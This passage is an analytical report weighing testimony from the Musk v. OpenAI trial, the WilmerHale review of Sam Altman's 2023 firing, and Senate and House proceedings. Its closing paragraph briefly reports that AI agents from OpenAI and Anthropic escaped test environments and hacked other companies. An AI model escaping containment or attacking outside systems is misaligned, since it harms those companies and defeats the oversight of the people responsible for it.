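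At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had all sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The four are not independent sources on every point. Toner said the decision began when Sutskever approached her. Murati had supplied much of Sutskever's memo, and both of them spoke to the directors. The directors were therefore largely repeating Murati and Sutskever on Altman's treatment of his executives, but they had their own emails and experience of ChatGPT, the startup fund and the attempt to remove D'Angelo. McCauley also knew firsthand what she had or hadn't said about Toner.

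In the most quoted line from her deposition, McCauley said that "as was being reported to me", people in the company were copying Altman's lying, and that there was "kind of a culture of lying". Field and Lopatto's version of the video testimony leaves out "as was being reported to me", as does the Law360 headline in Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. McCauley was a part-time director who did not work at OpenAI, and she was careful to say that she had heard about the culture from others. Without the qualifier, she sounds as if she had seen it develop herself.

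### Altman's answers about his honesty

Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman if he was completely trustworthy. Bloomberg Government quotes Altman's answer as "I believe so", while The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes it as "I think so". The Mendocino Voice also reports that Altman avoided answering further questions directly until he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

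*Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* gives a fuller exchange, in which Altman looks less evasive. He conceded that he was sure there had been "some time in my life" when he had not, apparently meaning not told the truth. He denied telling lies to advance his business interests. Asked if he had misled people he did business with, he said "I do not think so", and when Molo asked if they thought so, he replied that he couldn't answer for other people. But DW reports that he first gave the "businessperson" line when asked about misleading people, and Molo had to repeat the question, so he did dodge at least once before answering.

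Molo continued through accusations from former colleagues, some going back nearly 15 years to Altman's first startup. After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted Molo to move on. Altman said he was not aware of everything the earlier witnesses had testified to but did not agree with them.

Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The directors' 2023 statement had accused him of a lack of candour but did not use the word "lie". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, as Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco reported in *'Are you completely trustworthy?'* This denial of intent is compatible with most of what Toner and McCauley described, because a chief executive can leave directors uninformed through haste or indifference. It is hardest to reconcile with the cases where they said he told someone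 a specific falsehood, such as the one about McCauley's opinion of Toner.

### Secrecy and speed

According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, a day before they told him. Toner acknowledged in her testimony that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side. The board had not pulled their HR files or asked for the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers. Field and Lopatto observed that Toner smiled when questions annoyed her, as these sometimes did.

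Sutskever is the only one of the four whose reported testimony gives a direct reason for the secrecy. He said he feared what Altman would do if he found out. McCauley's remark that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" suggests she felt something similar. Fear of alerting Altman would not explain their silence once he knew, but it would explain most of the omissions, since a request for HR files or a call to Microsoft might easily have got back to him.

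Altman testified that on the firing call the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain why. He said he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it", and they told him it was too late to stop. Nadella said he got no details either and thought the board was "sort of amateur city" (Lopatto (2026), live blog). Molo suggested to Nadella that "not consistently candid" was a definitive explanation. Lopatto disagreed, recalling that people wondered at the time whether Altman had committed a crime.

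Murati also testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent. She said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. All three critics wanted Altman in charge or had money at stake, but their accounts agree with Toner's concessions and with Sutskever's opinion that the process was rushed.

Murati's complaint is harder to accept than Altman's or Nadella's, because in the early hours of Monday 20 November she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. The board may have explained itself to her too late, but she must have known some of the reasons before then, because they had come from her.

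### Murati on both sides

Murati's dissatisfaction with Altman was at least a year old. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, she wrote that "constant panic" around projects and people was generating "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because she did not want to "find out from others". She also wrote that his position on a $100 million revenue target was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". The document is good evidence that she did not invent her criticisms for the board or the lawsuit, but it is mostly about poor management and contains little about lying.

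In video testimony, Murati called her criticism "completely management related", but according to Khaleej Times she also said that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she accused him of making a false statement about a safety review, and that she had checked the statement with the executive Jason Kwon. Bloomberg Government reported her as saying that *Musk* was "creating chaos" among executives, while Khaleej Times reported that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony. Her criticism doesn't imply that she thought he should have been fired, and she testified that she wanted him to stay.

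Her messages from the weekend show how hard she worked for that. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. At around 2.30 am he asked whether things were "directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she replied. She told him the board did not want him in the meeting and would install a new chief executive that night, and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Later that morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign". She was also the first person to sign the employees' letter.

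Toner said, as Field reported it, that Murati waited to see which way the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the firing and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to it. The texts show Murati passing the board's position to Altman, whom it had just fired, and asking Nadella for public support, so "passive" is accurate only as a description of how she seemed to the board.

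The two women's accounts also differ over Murati's replacement as interim chief executive. Murati signed a letter complaining that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". Toner said that Murati had been unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Murati may have set that condition and still resented being replaced. Hundreds of employees also signed the letter, which attacked the board's process. As far as Toner could tell, they did not know that Murati, the first signatory, had helped to start that process.

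### Why the board gave way

Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman said he was watching years of his life "be destroyed", and Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the company would collapse. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murati and Altman were in constant contact that weekend and Sutskever had heard the prediction of collapse from OpenAI's executives. The danger was real, but some of the people predicting that staff would leave were adding to it by organising the letter in which staff threatened to leave.

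McCauley said she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account of the calls is second-hand, so an employee who took one would be a better witness.

Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat credible. Nadella testified that what began as people leaving turned into talk of a new company, and that he wanted Altman and Brockman to join Microsoft rather than start a competitor. "I just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band," he said. He had told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and he testified that he was trying to reassure people that everything would not crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Zilis called the remark "terrifying" because to her it meant complete control. She had left the board by then and was reacting to a public statement, so she had no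 inside knowledge of what Microsoft could make the directors do.

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three were still a majority of the four remaining directors, so his switch alone did not defeat them. Murati had told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" and that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The directors agreed to a deal the next day, so either she had misjudged them or they had changed their minds. Press reports of Toner's and McCauley's testimony describe the pressure on the board but do not quote either woman's reason for giving in.

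Altman said he was at first too angry and hurt to want to return, and was tempted by pure research and an easier life at Microsoft. He later became "willing to run back into the burning building to try to save it". His key condition was that a "stable" board that "would work with me" replace the old one, which implies that he was bargaining over who would oversee him. He sounded more flexible in his texts that Sunday night, telling Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". But in the same exchange he said that he and Nadella had rejected a board "configuration" that D'Angelo was trying to arrange.

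The replacements' independence is harder to judge. Nadella said that of the 14 people Microsoft proposed, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, ever joined the board, and that she joined later. McCauley doubted that Taylor could make "disinterested decisions" about Altman, because Altman had proposed him for the board before the crisis. She also recalled, hesitating several times, that Taylor had told D'Angelo in an interview that he had known Altman for a very long time. If so, Taylor had been open about the connection, but McCauley was testifying from memory about what D'Angelo had said.

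Taylor does not appear to have been asked about this in the testimony that reporters covered. He spoke mainly about OpenAI's finances and Musk's attempt to buy it, which the new board rejected because it did not think one person should control the mission. Molo asked Altman a related question, whether he would ever fire himself. Altman, who is chief executive of both the foundation and the company it oversees, said he had no current plans to.

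### The missing witness

Adam D'Angelo voted to fire Altman and then sat on the board that took him back. Whether he gave a deposition is unconfirmed. Heath did not name him among the people whose depositions the court unsealed in January 2026, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* does not list him among the witnesses from the first two weeks of trial. Neither list is presented as complete, and the docket or the parties' final witness lists would settle the question.

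Several of the accounts above are incomplete without his testimony. He could say what Altman told him about Poe in April 2023, which Toner knew only from others, and what Taylor disclosed in his interview. He could also say whether he asked Sutskever for screenshots, which Sutskever's deposition leaves open, and what he did to check the material he received.

D'Angelo is also the best potential witness on the reversal. Altman complained to Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", but in its statement that Sunday the board "firmly" stood by the firing. Perhaps the directors were divided, or perhaps Altman mistook D'Angelo's search for a compromise as the view of the whole board.

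## The WilmerHale review and its published summary

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review Altman's firing, well before any of these witnesses testified. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings in about 400 words. WilmerHale's lawyers could read internal documents and question people on both sides, so they were better placed than any journalist to find out what had happened. But people normally speak to such investigators without taking an oath, and the public has only OpenAI's description of what the lawyers concluded.

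### How an internal review works

When a chief executive's conduct is in question, directors usually hire an outside law firm and appoint a committee of uninvolved directors to oversee its work. The committee and the firm agree on the scope, normally in a private engagement letter. The lawyers then collect documents, interview people and report to the committee, which decides what to do and how much to tell the public. The lawyers can't subpoena anyone, so although employees who refuse to cooperate may lose their jobs, former employees and outsiders can decline.

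Directors choose law firms for this work largely because of attorney-client privilege. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent managers questionnaires about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that privilege covered what employees told the company's lawyers. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, gave privilege as the reason they favour law firms and said that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

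Because the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, lawyers usually begin an interview by warning the employee that they don't represent her and that the company may later disclose what she says. *An OA update*, a forum post from March 2024, repeated an anonymous report that WilmerHale was "not offering confidentiality" to witnesses. That would be standard practice, but it could still have discouraged employees from speaking frankly, because Altman was already back as chief executive and they would have been criticising him to his company's lawyers.

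### The review that OpenAI commissioned

The directors who had fired Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving the board, according to Ronan Farrow's discussion of his New Yorker article in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board under the same deal, interviewed several firms and chose the WilmerHale lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The Special Committee formally retained the firm on 8 December. OpenAI's announcement does not name the committee's members, and it is unconfirmed whether they included D'Angelo, who would then have been helping to assess his own vote.

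Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the firing, but they had a stake in the review's outcome. Altman had been back for over two weeks when they hired WilmerHale, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at another firm, said the probe "feels more like a showpiece" to restore investors' and employees' confidence, a remark repeated in Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He said this before WilmerHale had reported anything, so his remark is an informed suspicion, not evidence of how the lawyers did their work.

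Over three months, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, executives and the old board's advisers. Those numbers suggest a serious effort but don't show what the lawyers asked.

Accounts conflict on the review's scope. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale examined management and governance issues raised with the old board and others it identified itself. The forum post described an investigation "narrowly scoped to the firing", and thezvi, summarising the New Yorker, wrote that the investigation concentrated on narrow claims of possible crimes. The engagement letter would be the best evidence of what the committee asked WilmerHale to examine.

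The summary is also several steps removed from the evidence. Witnesses spoke to the lawyers, the lawyers briefed the committee, and OpenAI then told the public what the lawyers had found.

### Trust and candour

The review's central finding was a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that OpenAI did not explain what caused the breakdown. The phrase does not show who was at fault, since trust can break down because a chief executive misleads his directors or because they misjudge him. Altman gave the same explanation at trial, as The Mendocino Voice reported, but the summary had been public for two years by then, so his testimony does not independently support the finding.

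When OpenAI published the summary, Toner and McCauley said publicly that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. None of those words appears in the summary.

WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That statement accused Altman of not being consistently candid, so this finding is the least favourable to him. It means that the directors gave their real reasons, which counts against theories that they had a hidden motive, but it does not mean that their accusation was correct. Sutskever's testimony supports the finding. He told the jury that the board had chosen the phrase "not consistently candid" carefully, according to Lopatto (2026).

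The directors had also claimed in November that the firing followed a "deliberative review process", whereas WilmerHale found that they had acted without a full inquiry. Both findings can be right if "decision and rationales" excludes the process, but OpenAI did not point out the difference.

### Why "did not mandate" is not "did not justify"

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". Gerut misread this as a finding that the board "should not have fired Altman". Law360's *OpenAI Details WilmerHale Report As Altman Rejoins Board* reported more accurately that his conduct didn't require his removal.

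Conduct can justify a dismissal without mandating it. Together, the two findings mean that the board was free to either fire Altman or keep him. They do not establish whether firing him was wise or whether he deserved it.

Neither finding had to meet a demanding standard. US companies can normally dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, subject to his contract, so it would have been surprising if the directors had exceeded their discretion. The law also very rarely compels a board to dismiss anyone, so Altman could have been seriously dishonest without his conduct "mandating" removal in a legal sense.

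WilmerHale may have meant something looser, such as that a responsible board could reasonably have kept Altman. The finding would then be more favourable to him, because it would mean the lawyers found nothing as serious as a lie to directors about an important matter, which would arguably have forced a responsible board to remove him. OpenAI did not explain which standard WilmerHale applied, so the sentence can't establish that he never lied to the board.

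Jurors heard a stricter view from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice reported, but it was not his job to judge whether those assumptions were true.

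The directors on the Special Committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed "full confidence" in both. OpenAI did not claim that WilmerHale had made that recommendation, so it is wrong to cite the law firm as backing Altman's return.

### Product safety and the other excluded reasons

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of OpenAI's development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. AI safety could still have played a part in the firing, because the list leaves out Altman's statements to the board, which were the subject of the directors' complaint, and "product safety" most naturally refers to whether something OpenAI released was dangerous.

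Sworn testimony casts more doubt on this finding than on any other. McCauley accepted that Altman's misstatements about the Deployment Safety Board were a factor in his removal. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Murati swore Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board's review. Lopatto reported that Sutskever told jurors Altman's conduct made it harder to create safe AGI.

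The finding and the testimony are compatible if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but worried that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety checks. WilmerHale's finding would then be literally true but a poor guide to the directors' thinking, because their distrust of Altman was partly about safety.

Gerut also wrote that the review ended speculation that Altman had done something "nefarious". The reasons ruled out in the summary do not include conflicts of interest, though, and Toner testified that Altman's undisclosed ownership of the startup fund had troubled the directors. When OpenAI published the summary, it also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Those changes could be a response to WilmerHale's findings, but OpenAI did not present them that way, and they could equally be routine improvements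 by a new board.

### The rushed process

The findings about procedure have the best support. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner conceded most of this in testimony that Lopatto covered, and Sutskever called the process rushed. Their accounts are more credible because both had voted for the firing. In a passage that thezvi quoted, The New Yorker described a call after the firing in which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality". This does not contradict WilmerHale's finding, which was that he had no chance to respond before the board fired him.

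WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. This fits Sutskever's testimony that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

OpenAI's summary does not cover the legal advice the old board received. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports trial testimony that bad advice led to the way the board fired Altman, but also reports that outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. WilmerHale interviewed the old board's advisers and may well know what they recommended. But the new board controls the privilege over that advice, so the public may never learn what it was.

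### Oral briefings instead of a report

In its summary, OpenAI said that WilmerHale "briefed" the Special Committee several times, but did not mention a report. Journalists often assumed that the firm had written one. Law360 referred to a report in a March 2024 headline, and PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), relying on Reuters, said that OpenAI had not made "the report" public.

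In April 2026 Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the investigation had not produced a written report, as Tech Brew noted. Farrow said in his interview that they had confirmed WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, and that this had shocked many legal experts and people at OpenAI. He contrasted it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports of hundreds of pages. The comparison is imperfect, because those were listed companies in huge accounting scandals, while OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform. But it had a charitable mission, and its former directors had publicly questioned the chief executive's honesty.

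Oral reporting is lawful, and it protects a company because nobody can leak or subpoena a document that doesn't exist. The lack of a written report is a reason to give the summary less weight, since OpenAI could publish it without worrying that anyone would compare it with a fuller text. It is not evidence that WilmerHale found something terrible, because oral reporting has the same advantage whether the findings are mild or damning.

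People also disagree about who heard the briefings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received them. An anonymous person with direct knowledge, quoted by thezvi, called this "an absolute, outright lie". Taylor and Summers chose the firm and presumably heard its conclusions, so the dispute is probably about directors who joined in March 2024 or later. Each director could help settle this by saying whether they attended a briefing, which would not reveal any legal advice.

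### If there is no text to release

If the New Yorker is right, OpenAI could not meet a demand to release the report even if it wanted to. Other material could still show what WilmerHale learned:

| Material | Protection | How it could become public |
|---|---|---|
| The emails, messages and other documents that WilmerHale read | None merely because lawyers collected them | Discovery in a lawsuit, followed by filing or use at trial |
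| Lawyers' notes of interviews, which probably exist | Strong | OpenAI waives its rights or, rarely, a court orders disclosure |
| What directors remember of the briefings | Privilege | OpenAI waives it |
| Board resolutions adopted after the review | Privilege over any legal advice in them | Musk's lawyers attached a version to a motion, probably docket entry 403 |
| What witnesses know about the events | None for the facts themselves | Depositions, trial testimony or interviews |

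A future board could waive privilege and ask Sahni and Levin to write down what they found, but they would be relying on notes and memory. Summers left the board in November 2025, so only one of the two directors who chose the firm is still on it. Some directors told the New Yorker that doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation", according to thezvi. New investigators could publish their findings, but witnesses' memories would have faded and much of their testimony would already be public.

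### The ruling of March 2026

On 24 February 2026 Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep the review from the jury. PYMNTS reported that his lawyers argued OpenAI meant to present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence. They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent law firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts. In its 25 March order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed Musk's objections as undue prejudice, "selective privilege disclosures" and hearsay.

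Selective disclosure means revealing the favourable part of a privileged communication and withholding the rest. In *Chevron v. Pennzoil* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not use its lawyers' advice to show that its position was reasonable while keeping that advice secret. If OpenAI had told jurors that it kept Altman because of WilmerHale's findings, Musk could have argued that he was entitled, in fairness, to see everything behind them.

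Gonzalez Rogers granted Musk's request in part. She allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, because it was "neither surprising nor controversial" that an organisation would rely on legal advice. She barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation that OpenAI relied on, and barred OpenAI from bolstering its case by referring to the investigation's scope or nature. She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits: the board's proposed resolutions, the press release about the results, two emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati.

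She reasoned that such evidence would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk's lawyers would have wanted to ask who set the scope, whom WilmerHale interviewed and what it left out. OpenAI would probably have claimed privilege over many of the answers, and the WilmerHale lawyers might have had to testify. Both sides would have spent limited trial time arguing about the quality of the investigation, which the jury did not need to assess.

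The judge did not find that the review was biased or the summary inaccurate, and she did not rule separately on selective disclosure. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judge had excluded evidence of the investigation, which is broadly right but omits the testimony about consulting lawyers that she allowed. The exclusion kept jurors from hearing that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it also disadvantaged Musk by keeping out WilmerHale's conclusion that the old board had stated its real reasons for firing Altman.

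Press coverage of the trial contains almost nothing about the review. Lopatto's posts on Taylor's testimony don't mention what the Special Committee heard or why it didn't ask for a written report. Taylor was in a position to explain both, but the order barred him from describing the investigation, so his silence is not a sign of evasion. Tech Brew reported that Molo tried to bring up the New Yorker article while questioning Altman, and the judge quickly stopped him.

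## Testimony to Congress

Two people central to the firing have also testified under oath to the US Senate, Altman in May 2023, six months before the board removed him, and Toner in September 2024, ten months afterwards. Both testified about regulating AI, so they said very little about what the board discussed. Their testimony is more useful as a dated, verbatim record of public statements that others can later check against documents and sworn answers. Musk's lawyer did this at the 2026 trial with Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI.

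### How a hearing differs from a deposition

At a deposition, a lawyer who has already read the witness's emails can spend up to seven hours asking about a few events. A congressional hearing has no opposing lawyer. Committee members take turns asking questions, and each divides a few minutes among several witnesses. Members had seven minutes each when Altman testified and five when Toner did. Senator Lindsey Graham gave Altman one minute to say how AI could change warfare. The next member usually raises a different subject, so often nobody follows up on an incomplete answer.

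Most witnesses testify by invitation. They send the committee a prepared statement, which their lawyers or staff have often helped to write, and read a shorter version aloud. Members may send written questions afterwards. Four senators sent questions to Altman in 2023, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes his replies. Such replies are a good place to look for corrections to a witness's spoken testimony.

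Members rarely have internal documents to show a witness, because a committee gets a company's papers only if the company volunteers them, someone leaks them or the committee issues a subpoena.

Committees also differ on whether they swear in witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee does so by custom, and Senator Richard Blumenthal administered the oath at both hearings. Lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath, because only one of the four main federal laws that apply requires one.

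| Law | Oath needed? | What it punishes | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury (18 U.S.C. § 1621) | Yes | Wilfully stating something material that the witness does not believe | Five years |
| False statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001) | No | Knowingly lying about a material fact, or scheming to conceal one, in a committee's investigation or review | Five years |
| Obstruction (18 U.S.C. § 1505) | No | Corruptly impeding a committee's inquiry | Five years |
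| Contempt of Congress (2 U.S.C. § 192) | No | Defying a subpoena or refusing to answer a relevant question | One year |

Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 under section 1001 to lying to two congressional committees in a written statement. But that section covers a committee's "investigation or review", and courts have rarely had to decide whether a general policy hearing counts as either. The oath therefore mattered at the Altman and Toner hearings, which were both about possible AI laws.

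### What Toner told the Senate

In the six-page *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) spent one sentence on what she had learned as a director, which was "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She referred to the firing only as "the well-documented events of last November".

Blumenthal read Toner's sentence about guardrails back to her and asked what she had in mind, adding that he respected the limits on what she could discuss. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, published a lightly edited version of her reply. Toner said there had now been "enough public reporting" to illustrate the point, and gave two examples. In the first, Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. In the second, OpenAI launched the voice model GPT-4o the day before a Google event, though people inside OpenAI had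 worried that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time. Toner had left the board by then, so she knew about the second example only second-hand.

In her first example, Toner told the senators about a single episode involving India, Microsoft and the safety board, so she and McCauley almost certainly meant the same India episode in their depositions. But she didn't say when Altman knew about it or how the directors found out.

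Senator Josh Hawley asked more directly about the board's complaint. He reminded Toner that she had publicly accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and asked her to elaborate. She agreed to, as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". She named the Deployment Safety Board as one process she had been thinking of, then turned to OpenAI's later safety policies. She did not say what Altman had told the directors or what was wrong with it. A lawyer at a deposition would probably have asked her that next, but Hawley moved on.

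Hawley also wrongly suggested in his question that Toner had left the board partly because she felt unable to oversee Altman. She lost her seat in the deal that brought Altman back, but she did not correct Hawley. Someone quoting the hearing could easily attribute his version to her, although a senator's question is not testimony and a witness with five minutes may let an error pass.

Hawley then read out part of Altman's sworn testimony from 2023, which said that before releasing any new system OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" and "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". Asked if that was accurate, Toner said it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that the real issue was how much was enough and who decided. Toner was a critic of Altman who had voted to fire him, and she had good reason to call the statement false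 if she thought it was, so her concession counts in his favour. Her answer also shows how little he had promised, because almost any amount of testing could be called "extensive".

William Saunders, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, was more specific at the same hearing. He said the company often gave customers a product's release date before deciding how much safety work to do. After three years there, he could describe the pressure on staff but not what the directors knew about it.

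No senator asked Toner why the board had fired Altman, and she didn't volunteer an explanation. When lawyers asked her in a 2025 deposition, also under oath, she gave her reasons in detail. Her silence on the subject in the Senate is therefore poor evidence that the directors had no better reasons.

Anyone quoting the hearing should check the words against a recording. Hendrix's version has transcription errors, such as "4.0" for GPT-4o.

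### Altman's statement that he had no equity

On 16 May 2023 Altman told the senators that OpenAI was "governed by a nonprofit" and proposed a new agency to license powerful AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked if he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman said. He confirmed this when Kennedy asked, "Really?", and the questioning soon passed to another senator.

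Altman stood by his testimony that he had no equity in OpenAI. A month later he emphasised the point at a conference and explained that he already had "enough money", according to Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI because*.

Altman does not appear to have mentioned Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran until 2019, on either occasion. He had an indirect interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund that held a stake in the company. This interest was public before the lawsuit. Later in 2023, OpenAI stated on its web page about its structure that Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment before he worked at OpenAI full-time.

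Molo raised the omission when he cross-examined Altman on 12 May 2026. The site Powered by AI quotes him as asking whether Altman had failed to disclose the interest to the Senate. Altman conceded that he "didn't mention it in that testimony", but said he thought people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had considered Kennedy "a very sophisticated investor".

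Altman's explanation is a reasonable defence of what he literally said. An investor in a venture fund normally owns a share of the fund, not shares in the companies it backs, and has no say in what it buys. Tech Brew went too far in writing that Altman had denied having an equity stake when "it now appears, he did" have one. Under *Bronston*, his answer was not perjury if it was literally true, even if it misled Kennedy.

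The explanation works less well as a defence of his candour. Kennedy had asked about money, not the legal form of Altman's holdings, and Altman could easily have mentioned the fund when Kennedy replied "Really?" Most listeners would have wrongly concluded that he gained nothing when OpenAI became more valuable. How much he gained depends on the size of his share in the fund, which is unconfirmed. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman has repeatedly said that he has no *direct* stake, and his 2023 answer would have been much harder to criticise if he had included the word "direct". His written replies to Kennedy, which start on page 95 of the official record, would show whether the subject came up again.

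After the cross-examination, Altman's lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. "Unsubstantiated" does not fit this allegation, because Altman had admitted that he had an indirect interest and that he had omitted it.

Another exhibit Molo showed that day may matter more. It listed Altman's holdings, worth more than $2 billion in total, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). An executive with no shares in OpenAI could still profit if OpenAI signed contracts with companies he had a stake in. Kennedy did not ask about such holdings in 2023. The total is a later valuation, so the exhibit doesn't establish what Altman stood to gain then. He also testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies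 in which he had invested.

Few statements to Congress are as easy to test as "I have no equity". When Altman returned to the Senate two years later, he wrote in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", a claim that no document could prove or disprove.

### Requests for OpenAI's records

On 8 May 2026, while the trial was under way, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman asking for documents about the audit committee that OpenAI's new board had reportedly created to review conflicts of interest, including his own. It also asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers, past and present, and a briefing from a senior lawyer or other responsible officer. The request covered the period since 2015, and the committee gave OpenAI two weeks to respond.

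The letter attributes the firing to how little the directors knew about Altman's investments, but its source is a Wall Street Journal article from April 2026, so it is not independent evidence. Toner had testified that there was no single cause. The letter also says the board "requested that you step down", when the directors had fired him. The committee's chairman, James Comer, was explaining why he wanted information and had not yet investigated whether the press reports were right.

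One of those reports concerns Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money. According to the Journal, as quoted in the letter, some employees avoided a Slack channel about the deal because they feared their words "might wind up in court". If so, the prospect of a lawsuit was already reducing the written record available to future investigators.

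Comer's letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI could miss the deadline without risking a contempt charge. Neither a reply from the company nor a later subpoena has been confirmed. Even if OpenAI handed over everything, the committee would decide what to publish, and outside readers could not rely on the presumption of public access that applies to court files.

A congressional subpoena might obtain evidence that Musk's lawyers could not. Committees have long maintained that they need not respect attorney-client privilege, which protects much of what WilmerHale told OpenAI's directors. The Supreme Court cast doubt on that position in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), writing that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep the privilege. OpenAI would probably go to court before handing over legal advice.

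House Democrats sent their own letters that summer, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. The letters to the two companies carried 51 signatures, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Democrats also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make them do so. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight existed. The reported questions and demands concern safety incidents and the treatment of staff, not what directors discussed.

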